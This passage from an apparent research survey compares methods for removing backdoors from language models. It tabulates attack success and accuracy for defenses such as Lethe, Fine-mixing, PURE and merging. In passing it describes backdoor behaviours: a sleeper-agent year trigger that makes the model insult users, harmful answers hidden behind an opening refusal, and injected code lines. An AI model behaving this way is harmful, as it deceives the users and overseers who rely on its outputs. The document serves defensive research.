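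| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0%, 93.0% | 52.5%, 93.1% | 37.2%, 91.3% | 54.9%, 90.8% | 1.2%, 93.4% |

Lethe had the lowest ASR on every model and never lowered accuracy by more than three points. Fine-pruning's ASR was fairly close to Lethe's on Llama-2, but it lowered accuracy there by 12.4 points. On the other four models, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points and left an ASR between 26% and 48%. It may have pruned much more of Llama-2 than of the others, which would explain the larger drops in both ASR and accuracy.

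Lethe's figures also reflect its use of dictionary definitions, not just the merge. The merge alone left an ASR of 12.9% on Llama-2, close to fine-pruning and attention distillation, though with better accuracy. On the other four models it left between 1.8% and 13.0%, well below the other methods. So merging with a clean partner did better than pruning or attention distillation on this attack, but by less than the Llama-2 row suggests.

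Wanda's results varied the most, from an ASR of 20.0% on Llama to 73.2% on GPT2-XL. It also reduced Llama's clean accuracy on SST-2 to 0.0%, probably because the pruned model no longer printed a valid label for ordinary sentences. The model still gave the attacker's label to 58.0% of sentences containing the trigger.

### Combining removal and accuracy in one score

A table with two numbers per cell is hard to rank, so Chen and colleagues combine them into a defense score, the harmonic mean of clean accuracy (CDA) and the share of attacks that fail:

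$$\text{DS} = \frac{2\,(1-\text{ASR})\,\text{CDA}}{(1-\text{ASR}) + \text{CDA}} \times 100$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so a defense scores poorly if it either leaves the ASR high or badly damages the model. The DeepSeek-R1 7B results below show this for DTBA, which spreads its trigger over the turns of a conversation. GPT-4o judged whether answers to triggered prompts were harmful and whether answers to ordinary prompts were good.

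| Defense | ASR | Clean accuracy | Defense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 74% | 37.4 |
| Wanda | 30% | 14% | 23.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 85% | 74% | 24.9 |
| Attention distillation | 69% | 71% | 43.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 55% | 84% | 58.6 |
| Lethe | 16% | 85% | 84.5 |

The score is $2 \times 0.70 \times 0.14 / 0.84 = 0.233$ for Wanda and $2 \times 0.15 \times 0.74 / 0.89 = 0.249$ for fine-pruning. These are nearly the same, although Wanda ruined the model and fine-pruning left both the model's abilities and its backdoor intact. Both did worse than no defense. Wanda's lower ASR probably doesn't mean it removed any of the backdoor, because a model that answers 86% of ordinary questions badly will often fail to give a usable harmful answer too.

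Fine-pruning did much better against the same attack on Llama-2. It lowered the ASR from 38.0% to 3.5% and kept 93.5% accuracy, for a score of 95.0, compared with 93.0 for Lethe. Fine-pruning thus had the lowest ASR of any method on Llama-2 and the highest on another model. The chat test set had only 100 conversations, so a few answers can account for small gaps, but chance can't explain a difference this large between models.

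CleanGen scored highest on DeepSeek-R1, at 90.0, with an ASR of 11% and an accuracy of 91%. It intervenes while the model writes its answer and doesn't change the weights, so an owner who only wants safe answers from a model they run themselves may not need to repair them.

One weakness of the score is that it ignores the benign baseline, so it penalises a model for mistakes unrelated to a backdoor. On OLID, the never-poisoned RoBERTa-large that Tong and colleagues trained had an average ASR of 39.8% and an accuracy of 84.9%. That gives a score of 70.4, which Chen and colleagues would class as a middling defense.

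The score is also too high for classifiers that have stopped working. A model that labels every film review positive has an ASR of 0% if the attacker's target label is "negative", and its accuracy is about 50% because half the reviews are positive. Its score would be about 67.

### How plain fine-tuning compares

The comparison also includes a defense that needs no pruning, partner or teacher. Plain fine-tuning on clean data did nothing against CBA on Llama-2, but it did well against the other four attacks on the Emotion tweets. Each cell gives the ASR, clean accuracy and the defense score that follows from them:

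| Attack | Accuracy before | Plain fine-tuning | Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 91.3% | 100.0%, 93.1%, 0.0 | 3.1%, 92.9%, 94.9 |
| BadEdit | 73.5% | 8.7%, 94.4%, 92.8 | 5.2%, 84.3%, 89.2 |
| ROME | 70.9% | 5.2%, 91.6%, 93.2 | 3.6%, 83.4%, 89.4 |
| MEMIT | 76.0% | 3.8%, 93.9%, 95.0 | 4.2%, 82.4%, 88.6 |
| LWP | 87.4% | 0.3%, 94.2%, 96.9 | 2.0%, 92.7%, 95.3 |

Fine-tuning scored higher than Lethe in all four comparisons. The editing attacks had lowered the model's ordinary accuracy, and fine-tuning restored more of it than merging did. This suggests Lethe's main advantages are its results against CBA and its much shorter running time. Fine-tuning was also less reliable on DeepSeek-R1, where it left an ASR of 41.0% against MEMIT.

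The results for LWP are surprising, because its designers built it to survive fine-tuning, and in BERT it often did. Chen and colleagues' model is much larger, and their version of the attack started with an ASR of only 76.1%, so the backdoor may have been weaker.

### PURE and single-partner merging

Tong and colleagues tested PURE, which removes attention heads and then penalises concentrated attention, and two ways of merging the suspect with one partner. The table gives the average ASR over four attacks (BadNets, InsertSent, LWS and HiddenKiller) and then the average clean accuracy, all on RoBERTa-large:

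| Defense | SST-2 | OLID | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6%, 95.9% | 98.6%, 85.1% | 99.0%, 89.5% | 99.8%, 95.0% |
| PURE | 0.0%, 50.9% | 86.5%, 75.4% | 33.3%, 33.8% | 5.4%, 85.3% |
| Average with one partner | 64.9%, 94.3% | 58.0%, 84.8% | 72.4%, 88.5% | 89.9%, 94.2% |
| TIES with one partner | 95.6%, 95.5% | 49.3%, 84.7% | 88.9%, 89.5% | 99.3%, 94.8% |
| Module substitution | 6.6%, 91.8% | 44.1%, 84.6% | 16.8%, 86.4% | 3.7%, 91.4% |
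| Never-poisoned model | 8.9%, 95.9% | 39.8%, 84.9% | 22.1%, 87.6% | 1.0%, 95.4% |

#### Why PURE had an ASR of zero

On SST-2, PURE stopped every attack, but the repaired model's accuracy was 50.9%. This is the share of positive sentences in the test set (444 of 872), so the model evidently labeled everything positive. The attacks failed because the attacker's target label was "negative".

On OLID, the classifier also seems to have given every input the same label, but this time it was the attacker's. Against HiddenKiller, PURE left an ASR of 100.0% and an accuracy of 72.1%, which is exactly the share of test tweets that are not offensive. The MNLI figures are averages over three runs, so an ASR of 33.3% probably means that the model always gave the attacker's label in one run and never in the other two.

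Tong and colleagues blame the accuracy threshold at which PURE stops pruning. If the classifier starts out very accurate, PURE can remove so many heads before reaching the threshold that later training can't repair the damage.

The data probably mattered as well. On RoBERTa-large, PURE had to repair SST-2 classifiers with IMDB reviews. On BERT, Tong and colleagues gave it clean SST-2 sentences, as in PURE's own experiments, and it kept 91% to 92% accuracy. The ASR after PURE was 30.1% for BadNets (baseline 8.5%), 10.7% for InsertSent (baseline 3.5%), 66.4% for LWS (baseline 22.2%) and 28.7% for HiddenKiller (baseline 17.3%). The BadNets figure is about twice the 14.6% in PURE's own paper. Module substitution left a lower ASR than PURE against all four attacks but was three to five points less accurate.

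PURE also worked on RoBERTa-large in one test, where Tong and colleagues gave it all the clean training data for the task and searched for settings that didn't break the model. The repaired model had a BadNets ASR of 6.3% and 93.1% accuracy. But when they retrained it on a little poisoned data, its ASR rose to 19.4%, compared with 11.9% for module substitution after the same retraining, so PURE had left more of the original backdoor behind.

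#### Why one partner isn't enough

Averaging the suspect model with one partner preserved almost all of its accuracy but left most of the backdoor, as the earlier arithmetic for two-model averages predicts. Against BadNets on SST-2, the ASR was 84.4%. The result was worst on AG News, where the partner performed the task least well.

TIES left the ASR at 89% or higher on every dataset except OLID, where it did better than plain averaging. Adding DARE, which randomly drops part of each model's changes before the merge, didn't help, and the ASR was still at least 77.8% for every attack on every dataset. Tong and colleagues think that ordinary merging methods also preserve the backdoor because they are designed to preserve what each model can do.

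None of the four teams used a generative model to re-test the six-model merges that Arora and colleagues recommend, so these results don't count against those merges. The evidence that they work better than merging with a single partner comes mostly from the BERT results.

### Fine-mixing and attention distillation on chat models

Li and colleagues tested both methods on a backdoor modelled on Anthropic's sleeper agents. The model began its answer with "You are stupid" when the prompt contained "Current year 2023". They poisoned 5% of the training data, which came from either Alpaca or OpenOrca, two public instruction datasets.

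They then gave each defense 10,000 clean examples, either from the dataset the suspect had learned from or from the other one. Each cell gives the ASR with clean data from the same dataset and then from the other:

| Suspect model | Plain fine-tuning | Attention distillation | Fine-mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 99.9%, 5.7% | 93.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenOrca | 94.9%, 1.2% | 82.6%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
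| Qwen1.5-4B, Alpaca | 99.9%, 98.6% | 93.8%, 97.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Qwen1.5-4B, OpenOrca | 96.5%, 99.1% | 89.4%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 0.0% |

Fine-mixing removed the backdoor every time. Attention distillation's success depended on where the clean data came from. A harder version of the attack, in which the model picked one of several insults at random, gave similar results on Qwen, with an attack success rate of 0.0% after fine-mixing and almost 100% after attention distillation.

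But this version of Fine-mixing had advantages over the original. Li and colleagues used a partner model trained on the clean part of the suspect model's own training data. Instead of choosing weights at random, they kept the suspect's weights that differed least from the partner's, so the weights that the backdoor had changed most were the most likely to be replaced.

Lin and colleagues got less tidy results from the two methods. They planted three kinds of trigger (a word, a short phrase about the current year, and a paragraph) in models that they had trained on SST-2. Before any defense, the ASR was at least 88% in every case. Each cell gives the ASR after attention distillation and then after Fine-mixing:

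| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 1.0%, 2.8% | 54.0%, 17.2% | 98.0%, 8.3% |
| Phrase | 93.2%, 49.2% | 64.0%, 12.8% | 78.0%, 1.3% |
| Paragraph | 86.0%, 4.2% | 48.0%, 52.5% | 92.0%, 18.8% |
| Average | 60.1%, 18.7% | 55.3%, 27.5% | 89.3%, 9.4% |

Fine-mixing was clearly the better of the two on average, but it left a working backdoor in two of the nine cases, with no obvious pattern in which ones. The phrase trigger survived best in Mistral and worst in Qwen, and the paragraph trigger survived best in Llama-3. Clean accuracy stayed within about three points of the suspect model's throughout, so an owner who could check only clean accuracy could not have told the failures from the successes.

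In another test, Lin and colleagues trained models to open with a refusal and then give the harmful answer, so checking only the first words would miss the attack. Attention distillation and Fine-mixing both reduced the ASR to zero on Qwen2.5. On Mistral, the ASR was still 61.5% after attention distillation and 21.7% after Fine-mixing. The test used only 26 samples, so each answer changes the ASR by almost four percentage points.

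Two teams thus found that Fine-mixing beats attention distillation on models of four to eight billion parameters, and neither team had a stake in either method. Tong and colleagues also list attack success rates of 12% to 36% for Fine-mixing on AG News, but they copied these from earlier papers.

#### What the two methods cost in general ability

Li and colleagues also measured MMLU and the ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions. When the clean data came from the suspect model's own dataset, Fine-mixing lowered MMLU scores by 1.1 to 3.3 points and ARC Challenge scores by 0.9 to 4.4 points. Attention distillation lowered scores slightly less on average.

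When the defense used data from the other dataset, the change in MMLU depended on which dataset that was. For Llama-2, Fine-mixing with OpenOrca data raised the score of the suspect trained on Alpaca by 2.6 points, but using Alpaca data lowered the score of the suspect trained on OpenOrca by 5.6 points. Most of this difference comes from the data, since plain fine-tuning on OpenOrca raised the Alpaca model's score by 7.2 points, and plain fine-tuning on Alpaca lowered the OpenOrca model's score by 1.0.

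Comparing Fine-mixing with plain fine-tuning on the same data gives a steadier figure:

| Suspect model | Clean data | Extra MMLU loss from Fine-mixing | Extra ARC Challenge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | OpenOrca | 4.7 points | 9.4 points |
| Llama-2-7B, OpenOrca | Alpaca | 4.6 points | 9.6 points |
| Qwen1.5-4B, Alpaca | OpenOrca | 0.8 points | 2.1 points |
| Qwen1.5-4B, OpenOrca | Alpaca | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |

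So the Alpaca model lost capability despite its apparent gain. Fine-mixing lowered Llama-2's scores by nearly five points on MMLU and more than nine on ARC Challenge, regardless of the dataset. Qwen's scores fell much less.

### Running time, data and compute

Chen and colleagues timed each defense on Llama-2. The chat column covers three attacks:

| Defense | Minutes, Emotion (CBA) | Minutes, chat |
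|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 18 | 12–13 |
| Fine-pruning | 38 | 27–31 |
| Lethe | 34 | 19–23 |
| Attention distillation | 174 | 160–183 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 227 | 153–162 |

Wanda is fast because it doesn't train anything. Fine-pruning and Lethe both train on 10% of the clean data, and Lethe trains only small LoRA additions. On Emotion, attention distillation took about five times as long as Lethe and left a higher ASR. The long times for distillation and plain fine-tuning suggest that they used more data or updated more weights than the other methods. If so, the good results of plain fine-tuning are partly due to the extra data or weights.

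After the repair, all of these models took 13 to 14 minutes to run on the Emotion test set. Neither Lethe's added definitions nor Wanda's deleted weights made a measurable difference to speed.

The other teams' times can't go in the same table because their models and hardware differ. The four minutes that Tong and colleagues report for their search don't include training the partner. Averaging takes even less work if the partners already exist.

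Training a partner model can take more computing time than any other step in the defense. Li and colleagues needed about an hour on two Nvidia H800 cards to plant a backdoor in Llama-2-7B with the Alpaca data, and about five hours with OpenOrca. The clean partner for their version of Fine-mixing was trained on nearly the same amount of data, so it probably took about as long. A defender with that much clean data and computing time could retrain the model instead of using the defense.

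The methods also differ in what data they need:

| Defense | What the testers gave it |
|---|---|
| Wanda | A small sample of ordinary text, in its own paper |
| Fine-pruning, Lethe | 10% of the clean training data (1,600 tweets for Emotion) |
| Attention distillation | 10,000 clean examples in Li and colleagues' tests |
| Fine-mixing | The same 10,000, and a clean partner trained on far more |
| PURE | A full clean dataset for the same or a similar task |
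| Averaging with one partner | No data, but a partner that does the same task |
| Module substitution | A partner and part of the poisoned training set |

The fastest methods, Wanda and averaging with one other model, were among the least effective. Lethe offers the best balance of speed and backdoor removal in these tests, but it requires the clean base model and some clean data for the task.

### Which abilities the tests covered

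Most of the accuracy figures come from one narrow task per model, usually the one the suspect model was trained on. The ARC Challenge results suggest that a model can keep its accuracy on film reviews while losing much of its science knowledge. Lin and colleagues tested general knowledge with MMLU, and Li and colleagues used both MMLU and science questions. Chen and colleagues relied on GPT-4o's yes-or-no judgments of chat answers, which probably miss small drops in quality.

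Chen and colleagues also tested programming with HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. The backdoor for this test made the model insert the line `print("pwned!")` into its code. Their backdoored Llama model solved 7.3% of the problems, or about 12. After Wanda or fine-pruning it solved none, but it still inserted the attacker's line in 32% and 35% of triggered answers, respectively. Attention distillation cut the solved share to 3.0% and left an ASR of 28%. Lethe removed the backdoor and kept all 12 solutions, but the model had little programming ability to lose. A modern coding assistant has far more, and these results don't show how much of it would remain.

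The four teams' comparisons don't test long documents, tool use, or whether a repaired model still refuses harmful requests that contain no trigger. The last omission is serious because merging and fine-tuning change the weights that hold a chat model's safety training, and distillation has weakened that training in other experiments.

Few of the comparisons include a model that was never poisoned. Tong and colleagues report results for one for every dataset and attack, which makes their tables the easiest to interpret.

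### Which models and backdoors the tests covered

The largest suspect model in any of these comparisons was Llama-3-8B. Chen and colleagues also ran Lethe on Llama-2-13B, but did not test the other defenses on it. The smallest were BERT and RoBERTa-large, which have well under a billion weights, and the only direct comparisons of PURE and single-partner averaging used those two models. There is no direct evidence about which method to choose for a 70-billion-weight model.

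Coverage of backdoor types is also uneven:

| Backdoor | Which comparison includes it |
|---|---|
| Rare word or fixed phrase | All four |
| Synonyms or unusual grammar | Tong and colleagues, classifiers only |
| Several words together, topics, or turns of a conversation | Chen and colleagues |
| Direct edits to the weights | Chen and colleagues, Lin and colleagues |
| Poisoned human feedback | Lin and colleagues |
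| The current year, as in sleeper agents | Li and colleagues, Lin and colleagues |

None of the four teams re-tested resetting layers, distilling into a clean student, or W2SDefense, so the results for those come almost entirely from the papers that proposed them. No team compared fine-pruning with Fine-mixing, or compared Lethe with module substitution, the two single-partner methods that did best in their own tests.

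Li and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both used the trigger from Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, but their models were much simpler, so these results need careful interpretation. Li and colleagues' models opened with a fixed insult and then usually answered the question normally. None of the four comparisons includes a model trained to reason about a hidden goal, as some of Anthropic's were.

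Backdoors can also return after more training, as some did in the replication on open models. Of the four teams, only Tong and colleagues tested for this, and only with sentiment classifiers. For chat models, any ASR of zero in these tables was measured right after the repair, before any further training.
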